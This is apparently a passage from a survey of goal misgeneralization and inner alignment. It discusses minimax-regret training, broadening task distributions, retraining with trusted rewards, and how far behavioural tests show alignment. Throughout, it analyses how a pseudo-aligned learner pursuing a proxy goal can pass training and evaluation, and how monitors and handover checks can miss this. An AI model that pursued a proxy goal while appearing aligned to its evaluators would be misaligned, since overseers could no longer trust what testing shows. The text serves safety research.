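Training can include situations that would expose a wrong goal, but too few of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing situation, at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible, where all returns lie between 0 and 1.

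Suppose distinguishing situations have probability $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training accepts at least one policy that maximizes the proxy in deployment and has a true return more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that always follows the proxy and, in distinguishing situations, follows it in one of the costly ways. In training, the policy loses at most 1 in distinguishing situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of situations.

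With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the proxy policy's training regret is at most 0.01, half the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If distinguishing situations make up 0.9 of deployment and $C=0.8$, its deployment regret is more than $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. This is within the density-ratio bound, under which a training regret of 0.01 can grow to 0.9 because distinguishing situations are 90 times as common in deployment as in training.

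The theorem shows that such a policy would pass, but not that training would find it. That depends on the biases of the training process, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately do not model. The theorem also assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in. A meta-trained learner has to infer its task, but part of the argument still applies. If histories that only distinguishing tasks can produce occur in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of trials, then the learner's responses to those histories can change its average training return by at most $\varepsilon$. A learner that maximized return exactly would still have to respond optimally to every history it reached in training.

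### Training against the worst case

The same paper examines a different training objective, minimax expected regret, which goes back to Savage. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution of situations that gives the policy its highest expected regret, and training minimizes this worst-case regret. If a policy heads for the corner, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

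Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution over the specified situations. A policy that observes its situation can respond optimally in each one, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any situation. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the shortfall in the example above would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.72. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret.

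A learner that has to discover its task cannot reach zero regret everywhere, and this weakens the theorem. Let $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ on a distribution $\Lambda$ of situations. The partially observable version guarantees a return within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best that such a learner could achieve in deployment, where

$$g=\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_{\pi}G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})$$

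The first term is the worst-case regret that no learner can avoid, and the second is the unavoidable regret in deployment.

The gap $g$ can make the guarantee almost worthless. Suppose a learner gets one pull on a machine with ten levers, of which exactly one pays 1. A light marks that lever on some machines but not on others. Without the light, no learner can keep its worst-case regret below 0.9. A learner that ignores the light and pulls a random lever has a regret of 0.9 on every machine, so it satisfies the minimax criterion. If every machine in deployment has a light, then $g=0.9$, and the theorem allows this learner's regret of 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the criterion so that training continues to reduce regret elsewhere once the worst case cannot improve.

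They tested the approach in three grid-world mazes. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, it had to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and in the third it had to collect keys to open chests. The agents had no memory and observed the whole maze, so the experiments concern the fully observable theorem.

Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced agents that pursued the proxy unless enough of the mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. The necessary share was about 10 percent in the corner and key games and about 1 percent in the dish game. Regret-based training stored mazes on which the agent seemed to have high regret and returned to them often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing. The most flexible version also edited stored mazes to create similar ones. When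 the researchers gave it the true maximum return for each maze, it worked in all three games at every positive share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

Without that information, the method had to estimate the maximum from the best return so far. In the key game, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated the agents' regret in those mazes and neglected them. The editing version then did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing mazes never came up on their own and the edits could not create them. When the edits could create them, this sometimes prevented the failure.

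This assumes that once developers find situations where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behavior, they can train the learner in them, and that the reward is correct there. Maximizing worst-case return is no substitute for minimizing worst-case regret. Some situations offer little return to any policy, so a learner can maximize its worst-case return while still pursuing a proxy in other situations.

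### Widening the task distribution

Developers could also broaden training until few tasks lie outside the training distribution's support. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to take this idea to its limit for prediction by generating training sequences from random programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. In the ideal version, a source whose shortest program is $K$ bits long has a prior probability of roughly $2^{-K}$. Every computable source then has nonzero probability, and an exact Bayesian predictor can learn any of them with a total log loss about $K$ bits higher than if it had known the source from the start. This ideal predictor, known as Solomonoff induction, is uncomputable.

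Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit programs to 1,000 steps and 256 output symbols. Transformers trained on the resulting sequences became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In separate tests on simpler statistical sources, Transformers trained on 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs still performed well. The researchers call the assumptions behind convergence to the ideal unrealistic and do not claim that their networks are universal. They add that random programs may give little probability to the tasks people care about.

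A positive prior probability guarantees little for an approximate learner if the probability is tiny. For a source with a 20-bit program (the bottom row of the table above), the penalty for approximation can be 500 times the penalty for identifying the source. Li and Teng prove that penalties of this order occur for infinitely many computable sources. The choice of universal machine also matters. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, training under one machine's prior and testing under the other's can multiply the approximation term by $4^c$, or about a million for $c=10$.

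Their analysis also supports a more modest remedy. If developers give a family of tasks a tenth of the training data, the top row of the table gives the guarantee for that family as a whole, however rare it was before. But they have to know which family matters. Suwandi adds that more tasks do not help with actions that training rarely tries, because only data from different behaviour can do that.

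Training on a broader range of tasks affects the learner's goals only if the rewards vary too. Suppose training includes some mazes in which doors give reward and others in which red objects do. When the learner then finds a blue door and a red object, its prior allows for either goal, and it can look for evidence of which is right. This is an improvement on an agent that has only ever found red doors. But if no reward arrives to show which goal is right, the learner still has to choose by its prior, which may not match what the designer wants.

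### Retraining when the tasks change

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike's remedy is to retrain on the new tasks with a trusted reward function, which requires developers to monitor for changes in the tasks. Leike argues that this reduces the inner alignment problem to reliably evaluating what the system does, a problem developers must solve anyway.

This proposal depends mainly on the trusted reward. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always reads zero from then on. If developers reward answers that match the gauge, retraining teaches the AI to report calm weather in a storm. The developers need an independent source, such as another station, which they don't have for many questions.

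Leike adds that a reward model trained on human feedback must be updated fast enough to keep the agent from overfitting to the model's errors on the new tasks. The agent can itself change the tasks faster than the reward model keeps up. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the agent must also explore safely until the retraining takes effect. In the example with a shortfall of 0.72 per trial, the total would exceed 36 if nobody noticed the problem for 50 trials, and the proposal does not protect against a single catastrophic trial.

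Detection can also fail. If a learner relies on the floor of a T-shaped maze to locate the reward, and the floor later stops indicating where the reward is, the learner still encounters only familiar floors and familiar reward locations. A monitor that checks each feature separately would not detect the change. Training agents to avoid unfamiliar options, as in the experiments with yellow marbles, has the same weakness, because the agent must first recognize that something is unfamiliar.

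Another safeguard is to hand control to a human mentor when prospects look poor. Suwandi shows that an approximate learner makes the same handover decision as the ideal learner only if the expected return is far enough from the threshold for handing over. After a history that occurs once in 1,000 training trials, the approximate learner's error can be 1,000 times its average. A learner can also match the ideal learner's handover decisions and still fail at a task. In the example with the left and right tasks, neither learner would ever ask for help, but in a task that rewards going left, one always succeeds and the other always fails.

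### What the evidence is worth

Hubinger and colleagues' terms "robustly aligned" and "pseudo-aligned" apply only to a learner that has a mesa-objective. If it has one, agreement with the Bayes-optimal agent on training tasks shows that the learner performs well on those tasks and that pursuing its objective achieves nearly the highest training return. This supports a claim about average return on the same distribution, and a weaker claim about the same tasks in moderately different proportions. It does not show that the learner is robustly aligned, because a pseudo-aligned learner could agree just as closely.

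Agreement on training tasks can still eliminate many wrong goals. Suppose we initially consider three learners equally probable. The first pursues the true goal, the second pursues a proxy that lowers its return by 0.8 in 1 percent of training tasks, and the third pursues a proxy that lowers its return by the same amount in half of them. If we accept only learners whose average return is within 0.02 of the maximum, the second passes because it loses 0.008 on average, but the third loses 0.4 and is rejected. The probability that we have the aligned learner rises from 1/3 to 1/2. More varied training tasks eliminate more proxies.

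The defender can also look at individual tasks instead of averages. Among 300 tasks from the training distribution, the chance of finding at least one that exposes the rarer proxy is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. An evaluator who examined each result would probably notice the failure, even though it would barely change the average return.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) develop a theory of this kind of testing. They represent the designer's intention by a large family of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. Exceeding the threshold on one requirement cannot make up for failing another, and a rare hazard can have its own requirement. Developers train on some requirements and test on others drawn from the same family. In the simplest version of the test, about 3,500 new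 requirements and 70,000 examples are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95 percent confidence, how much worse the system does on the whole family than on the training requirements. These sample sizes do not depend on the size or design of the network. For a meta-trained learner, each requirement could be a type of task with a minimum acceptable return.

This is the best case for treating behavioural agreement as evidence of alignment, and it is strong for the requirements that the family represents. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing a family that captures the designer's intention remains an open problem. If a proxy meets every requirement in the family, a learner that pursues it is just as likely to pass the tests as an aligned one, so passing doesn't change the odds between them. In the red-door mazes, for example, no number of held-out tests would help until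 someone thought to include a blue door.
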